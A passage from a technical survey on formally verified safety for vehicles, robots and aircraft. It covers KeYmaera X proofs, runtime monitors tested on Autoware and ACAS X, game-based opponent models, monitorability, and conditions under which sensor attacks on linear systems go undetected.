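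This reduces interventions, but while the proved condition is violated, the guarantee covers only the short period predicted. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the car and on Flow*, the program that computes the positions. Flow* is one of the tools in which Qian and Platzer later found an error that made it declare an unsafe system safe.

### A military vehicle that did not fit its model

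In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues tried to move to a full-sized vehicle, an autonomous version of the Polaris MRZR. They worked with the US Army and wanted a derived monitor to guard a learned controller. Their model treats the vehicle as a point that moves on flat ground and can change its steering instantly. The proof took several person-months and was, to their knowledge, the largest safety proof anyone had done in KeYmaera X.

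Kopylov and colleagues first defined a reachable waypoint so strictly that the definition excluded too many of the waypoints the vehicle's planner produced, and they had to relax it and repeat the proof. The monitor then worked in a simple simulation, where an early version of the controller reached over 99% of the reachable waypoints. The real vehicle responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one. They retrained the controller on a more realistic simulation and reported that the real vehicle drove well, but they could not use the monitor on it because its behaviour differed too much from the proved model.

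The obstacle in this case was an inaccurate model, not a coding error of the kind that VeriPhy rules out. Even a correct monitor for such a model raises alarms that are justified but useless. It is worth measuring how often the real software and vehicle satisfy the model's conditions before installing the monitor.

### Measuring how well Autoware fits a proved model

In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) made this measurement for Autoware, an open-source driving system that researchers and companies use on real roads. The study covers the part of Autoware that receives a planned path and computes steering and acceleration. In the tested configuration, the steering controller picks a point ahead on the path and steers along the arc that leads to it. A separate controller adjusts the acceleration to reduce the difference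 between the actual and planned speed.

Ishii's abstract model is a slightly modified version of the waypoint model. It replaces Autoware's calculations with an arbitrary choice of curvature and acceleration that satisfies the conditions on path and speed. Autoware keeps switching to new waypoints as it drives, while the model keeps a single target until the vehicle reaches it. Later waypoints appear in the model only through their effect on the commands. Ishii re-proved the safety and liveness properties from scratch because current versions of KeYmaera X no longer support some of the old proof steps.

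A further proof covers vehicles that move according to the bicycle model, a standard simplification with one front and one rear wheel. If such a vehicle's starting state and all its commands satisfy the conditions, the abstract model has a matching run, so the safety property also holds for the vehicle's run.

Ishii wrote the monitor by hand, as a Python script that evaluates the conditions on recorded data after a drive. The script divides each recording into windows. A new window starts at every 50th step and lasts until the vehicle reaches the waypoint it was heading for when the window began, so windows can overlap. For each window, the script checks whether the starting state satisfies the proof's initial condition, whether every later step satisfies the conditions on path and speed, and whether the vehicle reaches the waypoint within the chosen tolerances.

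The 163 driving tasks were routes through a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, each starting and ending at a standstill. Ishii ran them on a simple simulator that comes with Autoware and on AWSIM, which has a physics engine. Seven tasks on the simple simulator and 19 on AWSIM left no recordings because planning or control failed. An earlier version of the paper counted 41 AWSIM tasks as failures, presumably because of a fault in how the experiments were run, and Ishii repeated them. The recordings gave 2,651 to 2,817 windows on the simple simulator and 1,972 to 2,054 on AWSIM, depending on the tolerances.

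The table shows percentages of windows, with the simple simulator before the slash and AWSIM after it:

| Position tolerance | Speed tolerance | Initial condition false | Passed all checks, reached target | Failed a check, reached target | Failed a check, missed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.8 m/s | 9.4 / 11.2 | 83.9 / 77.3 | 1.1 / 1.2 | 5.7 / 10.3 |
| 0.05 m | 0.8 m/s | 9.5 / 12.7 | 63.9 / 43.7 | 6.6 / 3.8 | 20.1 / 39.8 |
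| 0.8 m | 0.8 m/s | 9.5 / 11.4 | 84.9 / 80.7 | 1.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 5.6 |
| 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 9.5 / 11.2 | 70.4 / 66.5 | 3.0 / 2.8 | 17.2 / 19.5 |
| 0.2 m | 3.2 m/s | 9.4 / 11.1 | 84.6 / 77.7 | 4.5 / 6.4 | 1.5 / 4.8 |

On both simulators, and at all 42 combinations of tolerances that Ishii tried, no window that passed all the checks missed the target.

The safety proof predicts this zero. On a straight road the path condition is |y| < p, so a vehicle that still satisfies the condition when it draws level with the waypoint passes within p of the waypoint. The speed condition ensures that the speed is in range by then. Any other result would have pointed to an error in the script or to motion that the model's equations don't describe. The AWSIM result is more informative because AWSIM's vehicle does not follow the bicycle equations exactly.

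Two groups of windows could not contribute to this result. In about a tenth of all windows, the starting state did not satisfy the initial condition, for example because the vehicle was already too far off the arc or going too fast for the remaining distance. The theorem does not apply to these, and Ishii did not classify them further. The script also dropped windows whose recording did not cover the whole approach to the waypoint, so a run that broke off early could not count as a miss.

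Tightening the position tolerance to 5 cm caused many more failures, especially on AWSIM, because Autoware does not drive that precisely. Loosening a tolerance helped much less. With a speed tolerance of 3.2 metres per second instead of 0.8, more vehicles counted as having reached the target, but most of these had failed a check along the way. A larger position tolerance makes the speed condition stricter, since p is part of the distance the vehicle needs for braking. Ishii concludes that a position tolerance of 0.2 to 0.4 metres and a speed tolerance of 0.8 metres per second best match Autoware's real accuracy.

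These numbers measure how well Autoware fits the model, and Ishii chose some of the model's parameters to suit the recordings. Autoware limits its acceleration commands to 1 metre per second squared, but the recordings contained larger values, so the model assumes a limit of 1.5. Some recorded values reached 2.5 and still violated the condition.

Unlike this script, a live guard would have to check each command before the vehicle carries it out and have a proved fallback ready. At the best tolerances, 6.8% of the windows on the simple simulator and 11.5% on AWSIM contained at least one violation, and each would have triggered the fallback. Ishii considers the script fast enough to run during a drive but leaves its use as a guard to future work. The script was also written by hand, so it lacks the proof of correctness that a monitor derived by ModelPlex has.

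### Monitors as judges of driving tests

A monitor that only reads recordings can still be useful during development, because developers need a way to judge whether a simulated run was acceptable. Checking only for collisions would miss a controller that broke the rules but avoided a crash by luck, and a crash alone does not show which decision caused it.

*Slow Down, Move Over* uses derived monitors for this purpose. The driving rules in the study come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the company Mobileye uses as a basis for its self-driving cars. RSS defines a safe distance between a car and the one ahead. Let v₁ be the speed of the rear car, v₂ the speed of the front car and ρ the reaction time. The rear car accelerates by at most a and can brake by at least b_min, while the front car brakes by at most b_max. The safe distance is then

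```
v₁·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v₁ + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v₂²/(2·b_max)
```

or zero if this is negative. It covers the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates for the whole reaction time and then brakes gently while the front car brakes as hard as it can. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8, the distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. At a safe distance both cars may accelerate or brake freely within their limits. When the distance is shorter, the rear car has to brake by at least b_min.

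The study proves in KeYmaera X that cars following these rules never collide, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other. It also proves that any shorter distance allows a collision in the model. Its translation of controllers into Python for simulation is also proved correct, but the proof treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, an assumption that VeriPhy avoids.

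In one test, the rear car's controller has a fault that lets it accelerate for one time step too long. The monitor raises an alarm at that step and identifies the condition that the controller violated. The cars collide only later, and braking at the alarm would have prevented the collision. The testers chose this scenario to bring out the fault. Finding subtler faults would require an automated search, which the study leaves to future work.

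The same set-up can reveal errors in a model that nobody has proved safe yet. If the simulated cars collide and the monitor has raised no alarm, the model permits the dangerous sequence of actions shown in the recording.

An alarm in a harmless run can also be informative, because it may mean that the model assumes too much about the other car. For example, when the distance is too short, the front car may brake by at most b_max, so its acceleration should be at least −b_max. The study's printed formulas for both the model and the monitor omit the minus sign. If the sign were also missing from the file given to the prover, the proof would still succeed, because the rear car can easily avoid a front car that speeds away. But the monitor would raise an alarm as soon as the front car braked normally while the rear car was too close.

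## How an opponent is written into the proof

In the traffic model, the front car may do anything within its braking and acceleration limits. Every safety proof about several agents similarly describes what the other agents may do. The modeller can have another agent follow a fixed course, move in any way within a physical limit, obey rules, or act as the opposing player in a game. Giving that agent more freedom makes the proof cover more opponents, but leaves fewer of the controller's own actions provably safe.

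### An aircraft that flies straight

The simplest description gives the other agent no choices. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) assumes an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed for airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend, for example at 1,500 feet per minute or more, but never to turn. It is meant to keep other aircraft out of a zone that extends 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically from the pilot's aircraft.

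ACAS X looks up its advice in a precomputed table of scores, and one part of the table has 38 million points. Verifying the table directly was infeasible, so Jeannin and colleagues first worked out the positions and speeds for which each advisory is safe. They assumed that a pilot reacts to an ordinary advisory within five seconds, then accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches the advised rate. After an instruction to climb, the aircraft therefore stays on or above a known curve. The advisory is safe if the intruder stays outside the protected zone for every position the aircraft could occupy on or above that curve.

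They then compared these safe regions with the advice in the table. Parts of the table were provably safe, but in some counterexamples, following the advice could let the intruder into the protected zone. They reported these counterexamples to the developers. Not every counterexample is a real danger, because the comparison rejects any advisory that is not safe forever, even if ACAS X would strengthen or reverse it a few seconds later.

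Advice that fails against an intruder on a fixed course deserves attention, since an intruder that never manoeuvres is the easiest kind to avoid. A pass is weaker evidence, because the advice may still fail if the intruder starts to climb.

### Any movement up to a speed limit

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, give the other agent far more freedom. Their robot drives among objects that choose a new velocity in every control cycle:

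```
v_o := (*, *);   ?‖v_o‖ ≤ V
```

An object may stop, reverse instantly or head straight for the robot, as long as its speed is at most V. In another version of the model, also proved safe, the object may change its velocity any number of times between two of the robot's decisions.

The safety claim covers every run of the model, and therefore every sequence of such choices. A pedestrian who steps into the robot's path by accident and an attacker who does it on purpose produce the same run. The proof assumes nothing about motives, so although someone has to justify V, nobody has to argue that the object is friendly, rational or predictable.

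The robot needs to know how much clearance it must have before it may accelerate. Let v be its speed, b its braking power, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest control cycle. In the worst case the robot accelerates for a whole cycle and then brakes to a standstill, while the object approaches head-on at speed V. The clearance has three parts:

- Braking from the current speed takes a distance of v²/(2b).
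- During the cycle the robot covers εv + Aε²/2. It is then faster by Aε, which lengthens its braking distance by ((v + Aε)² − v²)/(2b), or (A/b)·(εv + Aε²/2). Together this makes (A/b + 1)·(Aε²/2 + εv).
- The robot stands still after ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds. By then the object has covered V times that, which equals V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·εV.

The sum is the condition that Mitsch and colleagues use in their model:

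```
d  >  v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·( A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V) )
```

A robot moving at v = 4 m/s can brake at b = 2 m/s² and accelerate at A = 1 m/s², with a control cycle of ε = 0.1 s. A nearby object can move at up to V = 6 m/s. If the robot accelerates for one cycle, it covers 0.4 metres and reaches 4.1 m/s. It then needs another 4.2 metres to stop, for a total of 4.6 metres in 2.15 seconds. The object can cover 12.9 metres in that time, so the robot may accelerate only if the object is more than about 17.5 metres away. Almost three quarters of this distance allows for the object's motion.

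At 17 metres the robot is still safe, but it may no longer accelerate fully. The loop invariant requires a distance of only v²/(2b) + V·v/b, which is 16 metres, and full braking preserves the invariant. A refined version of the model replaces A in the formula with the acceleration the robot actually chooses. The robot then needs 17 metres to hold its speed and 16.5 metres to slow down gently, at 1 metre per second squared.

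The derivation assumes a straight path, but the robot also drives along curves. A curved path never takes the robot further from its starting point than a straight path of the same length, and the KeYmaera proof covers both. To simplify the arithmetic, the proof uses the larger of the distances along the two coordinate axes as d, so the robot may have to keep up to 1.4 times the necessary separation.

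### The object's part of the monitor

Mitsch and colleagues also derived a controller monitor from this model. Its overall form is

```
object  ∧  motion  ∧  ( brake  ∨  stay  ∨  accelerate )
```

Here `object` is the condition that the object's measured speed is at most the assumed maximum, ‖v_o⁺‖ ≤ V. (The article prints the symbol for the robot's direction instead of v_o⁺, but its text describes the object's velocity.) The clearance formula appears in `accelerate` and uses the object's newly measured position. The `brake` part contains no distance, since the robot may brake anywhere and should not delay braking to take a measurement.

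If the object is only 15 metres away, the clearance formula fails for acceleration, so the monitor rejects acceleration but still accepts braking. If the object moves at 7 metres per second and V is 6, the speed condition fails. This makes `object` and the whole formula false, so the monitor rejects every command, including braking. The robot should brake anyway, but the theorems about fallbacks no longer apply.

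### What counts as safe when others can move

No controller can stop an object from driving into a parked robot. The claim that Mitsch and colleagues prove is therefore weaker than "no collision ever happens". It states that the robot touches nothing while it is moving, a property known as passive safety. They also prove three variants. The table gives the clearance that each requires in the example, on the additional assumption that the object can brake at 3 metres per second squared and reacts within half a second:

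| Notion | What the robot guarantees | What the proof assumes about objects | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an object | They never move | 4.6 m |
| Passive safety | It touches nothing while moving | Their speed is at most V | 17.5 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves objects enough room to stop | They also have a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time | 26.5 m |
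| Passive orientation safety | It avoids objects it can see, and can stop within the area it has seen | Their speed is at most V | 17.5 m to visible objects |

A robot that is only passively safe may stop right in front of a vehicle that has no time to react. Passive friendly safety rules this out by adding V²/(2b_o) + τV to the clearance, where b_o is the object's braking power and τ its reaction time. The proof combines both kinds of dL statement to show that, after every run of the robot that ends at a standstill, the object has at least one run in which it stops in time. It does not assume that the object will stop. The extra nine metres therefore help a careless driver avoid an accident, but they don't protect the robot from a driver who wants to hit it.

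Passive orientation safety weakens the safety claim for robots that cannot see behind them. A collision does not count against the robot if the object came from outside its field of view and the robot stayed within the area it had seen. This is reasonable on a road with lanes, but it also means that an attacker can hit the robot from behind without contradicting the theorem.

If every moving agent obeys passive safety, no collisions happen, because a collision needs at least one moving party. A proof can take as a premise that other agents follow such a rule. *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) extends dL with contracts for systems that run in parallel and exchange messages, such as two cars in a convoy. Each contract contains an assumption about incoming messages and a commitment about outgoing ones, so one car's proof can rely on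 the other car's commitment without examining its software. An adversary has no reason to keep a commitment, so a proof that has to cover an adversary needs a premise that the adversary cannot break at will, such as a physical limit.

Assuming a speed limit for the other object is enough to prove that the robot is safe, but not that it makes progress. An object that obeys the limit can block the robot's path, wait for the robot to plan a new one, and block that too. To prove that the robot can cross an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues had to assume that the other vehicle never drops below a minimum speed, so it cannot stop in the intersection.

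### Games between a controller and an opponent

An ordinary dL safety claim, [α]P, requires P to hold after every run of α, whatever choices the controller makes. This requirement is too strong for a pilot, who may well have one safe manoeuvre and many unsafe ones. The proof should instead show that the pilot always has a safe option, whatever the other aircraft does, for as long as the encounter lasts. Nesting [α] and ⟨β⟩ can express a fixed number of moves and replies, but not an exchange of arbitrary length.

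Differential game logic (dGL) extends dL with a single operator. Writing `(β)^d` hands the choices in β to the other player. In a safety claim [α]P, the opponent makes all choices outside this operator and the controller makes those inside it. The formula is true if the controller has a winning strategy, that is, a way of choosing that makes P true however the opponent plays. The order of the choices matters:

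```
[ (x := 0 ∪ x := 1)^d ;  (y := 0 ∪ y := 1)   ]  x = y      // false
[ (y := 0 ∪ y := 1)   ;  (x := 0 ∪ x := 1)^d ]  x = y      // true
```

The controller chooses x, and its goal is to make x equal y. In the first line, it must choose before the opponent picks y, so the opponent picks the other number. In the second line, the opponent picks y first, and the controller sets x to the same number.

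A player who fails a test on their own turn loses, so a test inside `^d` restricts the controller and a test outside it restricts the opponent.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, used this logic to drop the assumption that the intruder flies straight. One round of their game has roughly this form:

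```
pick any advisory that lies in the safe region;
( a_o := *;  ?(−a_max ≤ a_o ≤ a_max) )^d ;        // own pilot
( a_i := *;  ?(−c < a_i < c);  move )*            // intruder
```

The pilot picks a vertical acceleration a_o. The intruder then picks its own acceleration a_i, below a limit c, and may change it any number of times before the pilot chooses again. The pilot has to move first because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration. The choice of advisory is outside `^d`, so the proof has to cover every advisory in the safe region.

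The winning strategy compensates for the intruder's worst-case acceleration. Let a_lo be the acceleration, at least g/4, that pilots normally use to follow an advisory. The pilot accelerates at a_lo + c in the advised direction until the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate relative to the intruder, and at c afterwards. Since the intruder contributes less than c, the relative acceleration in the first phase is always at least a_lo, as it was against an intruder that flew straight. The old safe region therefore remains valid. The strategy requires an aircraft that can accelerate at a_lo + c. No strategy can work in general against an intruder that can out-accelerate the aircraft.

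A separate model lets the intruder vary the horizontal closing speed between zero and a maximum, but not turn around and give chase. The safe region must be smaller in this model because the advisory has to be safe at every possible closing speed.

These models accept an advisory only if it stays safe forever, which would make ACAS X issue strong warnings so early and often that pilots would start to ignore them. The last two models accept an advisory that is safe for a limited time, provided that a permanently safe one is available afterwards. One of them includes an intruder that changes its vertical speed. None of the seven models allows vertical and horizontal manoeuvres at once.

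Cleaveland and colleagues proved all seven theorems in KeYmaera X. The proof script for the simplest model has 163 steps, and KeYmaera X checks it in 18 seconds. The scripts for the two models with follow-up advisories have about 3,000 steps and take 23 to 30 minutes to check. The article does not compare the new regions with the ACAS X table, so it reports no failing advisories beyond those Jeannin and colleagues found.

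The limit c on the intruder's acceleration is tight. The last model requires a_up > a_lo + 2c, where a_up is an upper limit on acceleration, usually g/2. With a_lo = g/4, c must be less than g/8. A pilot who follows an ordinary ACAS X advisory accelerates at g/4 or more, so an intruder following an advisory from its own collision avoidance system would exceed the limit. A designer can raise a_up, but must then also account for a wider range of positions for the protected aircraft.

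### Separating the controller's duties from the environment's

Assigning a choice to the wrong player can make a theorem true for an uninteresting reason, and Cleaveland and colleagues name this as one of the main difficulties of modelling with games. It could easily happen in the last of their models, where the pilot first announces an estimate c_o of the intruder's acceleration, and the intruder must then choose an acceleration a_i that satisfies −c_o < a_i < c_o. If the pilot announces zero, no acceleration satisfies the condition, so the intruder cannot move and the pilot wins without doing anything else. The published proof does not depend on this, because its strategy always announces the true limit c. However, one has to read the strategy to find that out, since the theorem establishes only that some strategy wins.

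To keep such roles apart, Rose Bohrer and André Platzer present Kaisar in *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), a language in which an engineer writes the model and its proof as one text. A question mark introduces a condition that the proof assumes, and an exclamation mark introduces one that the engineer has to prove. In an ordinary hybrid program, both would be tests and look the same. Kaisar also uses a constructive version of game logic, in which a proof that the controller can win must include a strategy that a computer could carry out.

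This separation matters for monitors because a fallback can meet a requirement that the normal controller violates, but no command can make a false assumption about the environment true. The robot's monitor has this limitation when an object exceeds V.

A monitor derived from a game proof also needs a stricter check on commands. In an ordinary dL proof, every command that passes the controller's tests is safe, so the monitor can use those tests. In the ACAS X game, the pilot's test only requires an acceleration between −a_max and a_max, so a monitor built from it would accept a dive towards the intruder. The monitor has to use the winning strategy instead and check, for instance, that a pilot who should be climbing has an upward acceleration of at least a_lo + c.

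A monitor must also evaluate the safe region quickly. Cleaveland and colleagues define their safe regions with quantifiers over all future times. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which uses ACAS X as a case study, describes that kind of formula as too inefficient to check in a real aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues had already derived an equivalent formula without quantifiers for the straight-flying intruder. It also works for the first model with a vertically manoeuvring intruder, because its safe region is the same, but each of the other regions would need its own formula.

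### The price of a wide bound

A proof for a higher speed limit V also covers all slower objects, so a cautious engineer might choose a very large V. In the example, doubling V from 6 to 12 metres per second increases the clearance from 17.5 to 30.4 metres. If only 17.5 metres are available, the robot may accelerate only at speeds up to 2.3 metres per second instead of 4.

Mitsch and colleagues calculated the highest safe speed for several small robots, with the nearest object 1.25 metres away in a corridor or 0.25 metres away in a doorway. In these three cases the acceleration and braking power are equal, and speeds are in metres per second:

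| Braking power | Control cycle | V | Corridor, objects still | Corridor, objects moving | Door, objects still | Door, objects moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.05 s | 1 | 1.48 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.025 s | 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 2 m/s² | 0.1 s | 2 | 1.85 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0 |

The third robot has the strongest brakes, but it cannot pass the door if objects may move at 2 metres per second, because the formula requires 0.42 metres of clearance before the robot may start moving.

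The article's list of safe distances for moving objects is unreliable because it repeats the figures for stationary ones. The formula gives 1.70 metres for the first robot at 1 metre per second, but the list has 0.61.

A more detailed model can recover some of the lost room. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version in which each object has its own maximum speed, for example zero for a wall and a low value for a pedestrian. This lets the robot drive close to walls, but safety now depends on telling the objects apart correctly. Another version uses an object's distance from the robot's planned arc, so a robot that circles on the spot needs less room than one that covers the same distance in a straight line.

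They also suggest using a lower V while only slow objects are around. In the example, that value would have to hold for the 2.15 seconds the robot needs to stop, even if an object that was slow when the robot measured it then sped up.

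## Which false assumptions leave a trace in the data

An object that has moved slowly so far may be unable to go faster, or it may be able to but not have done so yet. The sensor readings are the same in both cases, so no monitor can tell them apart. More generally, a monitor can detect that any assumption about an opponent is false only if the readings would have been different had the assumption been true.

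### Two runs with the same readings

A monitor's output depends only on the sensor readings and the machine's own commands. If an assumption is true in one possible run and false in another, but the monitor receives the same data in both, it gives the same output in both. It therefore either raises a false alarm in the first run or misses the violation in the second.

Neither more computing power nor randomness helps a monitor distinguish two runs that produce the same data, where the assumption holds in the first and fails in the second. If the monitor raises the alarm with probability q on these data, the probability of a false alarm in the first run is q and the probability of a miss in the second is 1 − q, so the two always add up to 1.

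Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, turns this argument into an exact criterion. A detector that raises the alarm at most D steps after any fault, and never in a fault-free run, exists if and only if no faulty run gives the same readings, up to D steps after the fault, as any fault-free run. The argument above shows that a pair of matching runs rules out the detector. If there is no such pair, the detector can consider all runs that the system model allows and that fit the readings so far, and raise the alarm when every one of them contains a fault. This happens at most D steps after a fault, because by then no fault-free run fits the readings.

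The deadline D matters for safety because a robot that needs two seconds to stop can't rely on a detector whose delay has no limit. In one of Bollig's examples, the reading changes permanently at some point after the fault, but the delay can be arbitrarily long. A detector therefore finds every fault eventually, but no fixed D is long enough for all of them.

For models with finitely many states, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether detection within D steps is possible. Bollig notes that for models with continuous clocks, questions about what an observer can know quickly become undecidable. Engineers of physical machines therefore usually have to look for matching runs case by case.

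A better sensor can separate two runs that used to look the same. If two runs still look the same, the designer has to choose between missed violations and false alarms. ModelPlex's monitor for noisy sensors accepts a step if some possible true value fits the model, so it accepts every ambiguous step and relies on the controller's safety margin.

An adversary can violate an assumption unnoticed only if a run that satisfies the assumption could produce the same sensor readings. Bollig calls a secret event opaque if an observer can never be sure that it has happened. Many events are neither opaque nor always detectable. Suppose a sensor measures an object's position every 0.1 seconds, and the proof assumes a maximum speed of 6 metres per second. An object that moves at 12 metres per second for half of that interval and then stands still covers 0.6 metres, the same distance as one that moves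 steadily at 6 metres per second. A monitor can't detect this short sprint from the readings, but it could detect one that lasted the whole 0.1 seconds.

### Kinds of assumption and what could refute them

The assumption "the object's speed stayed at or below 6 metres per second" is about what happened in one run. A single reading of 7 from an accurate speed sensor refutes it. Readings can also confirm it for the moments when they were taken.

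"The object cannot exceed 6 metres per second" is a capability bound. It covers everything the object could do, including things it never does. A reading of 7 metres per second refutes the bound, but no number of slow runs confirms it. Supporting evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as an inspection of the object's motor.

An assumption about capability can also set a minimum on what an agent can do. Passive friendly safety, for example, assumes that other vehicles have a minimum braking power. One hard stop confirms that a vehicle had that power, but a failure to brake doesn't show that the vehicle lacked it, because the driver may not have wanted to stop.

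An assumption can also be about an agent's aim, such as "the other pilot wants to avoid a collision". An aim predicts behaviour only in combination with the agent's beliefs and way of making decisions. A pilot on a collision course may want to collide, or may not have seen the other aircraft. Readings can therefore refute a combination of assumptions about aim, beliefs and decision-making, but not the assumption about the aim alone.

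Testing the assumption that the intruder's route does not depend on the patrol's position requires comparing several runs. A single run contains only one patrol position and one route, and any such pair is compatible with the assumption.

Finally, an assumption can be about how likely something is, for example that at most one encounter in 1,000 involves an object faster than 6 metres per second. No finite record can strictly contradict this, but a record can make it implausible. If the rate is one in 1,000, the probability of two or more fast objects in 100 encounters is about 0.5%. At the same rate, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no fast objects in 3,000 encounters. Both calculations assume that encounters are independent and that the rate stays the same, and an adversary who chooses when to move fast violates both assumptions.

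The safety proofs for the robot and the aircraft use only limits on movement. An engineer who wants to rely on an opponent's peaceful aims must first translate them into such a limit. A monitor can then check whether the opponent stays within the limit, but not whether the limit correctly represents those aims.

### What a finite record can settle

Many assumptions contain the word "never" or "eventually" and concern runs with no fixed end. The theory of monitorability covers which of these claims a monitor can decide from a finite record. After each reading, a monitor in Bollig's notes gives a final verdict of "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the claim, a final verdict of "false" if none does, and a verdict of "undecided" otherwise.

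A claim is a safety property if every run that violates it does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, the verdict on "the object never exceeds 6 metres per second" becomes "false" as soon as the object exceeds that speed, and otherwise remains "undecided" for as long as the object could still speed up. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) notes that, for safety properties in general, observing a program up to the present can reveal a violation but usually can't establish that the property holds.

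By contrast, a finite record can confirm "the object eventually turns back" if it includes a turn, but it cannot refute it, because an object that has not turned yet may still do so. No finite record can confirm or refute "the aircraft will keep transmitting its position again and again forever", because any silence may end and any series of transmissions may stop.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves that every safety property is monitorable for violation, meaning that some finite record refutes it, unless all runs satisfy it. This sense of monitorable is weaker than Bollig's, which requires that a final verdict stays reachable from every point of every run. For example, a transmission at the second step confirms the claim "the aircraft transmits its position at the second step, or it transmits again and again forever". But if the aircraft is silent at that step, no later event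 can settle the claim. It is therefore not monitorable in Bollig's sense, although one finite record is enough to confirm it. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* found such disagreements among many published definitions, and serious errors in some widely cited ones.

An assumption is easier to monitor if it has a deadline. A monitor can decide whether "the object turns back within 60 seconds" is true after at most 60 seconds, so an engineer who needs such an assumption should give it a time limit.

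The claim that every step of a machine fits its model is also a safety property. An alarm from an exact model monitor proves the claim false, while a long period without alarms leaves it undecided.

### Claims about several runs at once

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperties" in 2008 for claims that relate several runs to each other. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of runs. Each set contains all the runs of one system that satisfies the claim. A capability bound is a simple case, since a system satisfies "cannot exceed V" if each of its runs, taken alone, stays at or below V. A single run that exceeds V refutes the bound.

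The assumption about the intruder and the patrol is harder to refute. Suppose the patrol is in the north on Monday and the intruder takes the southern route, while on Tuesday the patrol is in the south and the intruder takes the northern route. Neither day is suspicious by itself. One way to state the assumption is observational determinism, which Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, explains as the requirement that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same observable outputs. The two days together refute the assumption if weather, traffic and everything else the intruder may legitimately react to were the same on both.

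This version is too strict for an intruder who sometimes varies the route at random. Finkbeiner also describes generalized noninterference, which allows such variation. For any two runs, the system must have a third that combines the secret input of one with the public inputs and outputs of the other. In this example, the intruder must also have been able to take Tuesday's northern route with the patrol in the north, as it was on Monday.

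No finite set of observations can refute this weaker version, because the missing run might occur in the next encounter. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) explains that claims of the form "for every run there is another run" generally have this problem, unless the monitor has further knowledge of the system. The paper supplies that knowledge through a generator, a function that constructs candidates for the missing run. If the generator covers every run the system could produce and none of its candidates fits, the required run does not exist and the monitor can report a violation.

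A programmer may be able to write such a generator for software, but a generator for an intruder would have to cover everything the intruder could do, and specifying that means assuming another bound on the intruder's capabilities.

Repeated encounters can still provide statistical evidence. If the intruder chose between two routes by tossing a coin, the probability of avoiding the patrol ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024. But a monitor that must protect a machine during the first encounter has data from only one run.

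A theorem prover can compare runs before any encounter takes place, because it works with models. Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues extended KeYmaera X for this purpose in *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (2019). In their introductory example, two cars accelerate from rest at rates of 1 and 2 towards a wall one unit away, and hit it at speeds of √2 and 2. The slower car has longer to accelerate, so comparing the cars at the same time doesn't settle which one hits harder. Kolčák and colleagues therefore rescale time so that both cars pass each point together.

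A proof can show that a system becomes less safe as some parameter increases, so that engineers can concentrate their tests on the highest value. If the parameter is an opponent's top speed, they could test one speed instead of many, but they would still have to justify the speed they chose as the maximum.

### Attacks that no monitor can detect

Control theorists have worked out the indistinguishability argument for attacks on machines with linear equations. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, whose journal version appeared in 2013, describe a system under attack by

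```
E·x′ = A·x + B·u,      y = C·x + D·u
```

where x is the physical state, y contains the sensor readings and u is the attack, which is zero during normal operation. The matrices B and D determine which parts of the process and which sensors the attacker can influence. Let y(x₀, u, t) be the readings at time t if the system starts in state x₀. An attack u is undetectable if there are two starting states x₁ and x₂ with

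```
y(x₁, u, t)  =  y(x₂, 0, t)      at all times t
```

In other words, normal operation from some other starting state would have produced the same readings. Because the equations are linear, one can subtract the right side from the left. An undetectable attack therefore exists if and only if some nonzero attack, from some starting state, keeps all readings at zero. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that this is equivalent to an algebraic condition. There must be a number s, which may be complex, and vectors x ≠ 0 and g with

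```
(s·E − A)·x = B·g      and      C·x + D·g = 0
```

For the water tank, E and C are 1 and A is 0. If an attacker can influence only the flow, D is 0 and the second equation becomes x = 0, which the condition excludes. Any tampering with the flow therefore shows in the readings of an accurate level sensor. If the attacker also controls that sensor, the condition has solutions and an attack can go undetected. A second level sensor outside the attacker's control makes the attack detectable again. Engineers can check this condition during design to decide where to add or protect sensors.

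Pasqualetti and colleagues also compare three types of monitor. Static monitors compare only readings taken at the same moment, so they miss every attack that affects the process but leaves the sensors alone. Dynamic monitors also use the equations of motion, as ModelPlex's model monitor does, and are much harder to evade. Active monitors add a test signal that the attacker doesn't know. The signal exposes some attacks, such as replaying old readings, but not an attack that meets the definition above. In a linear system, the test signal changes both sides of the equation by the same amount, so they remain equal.

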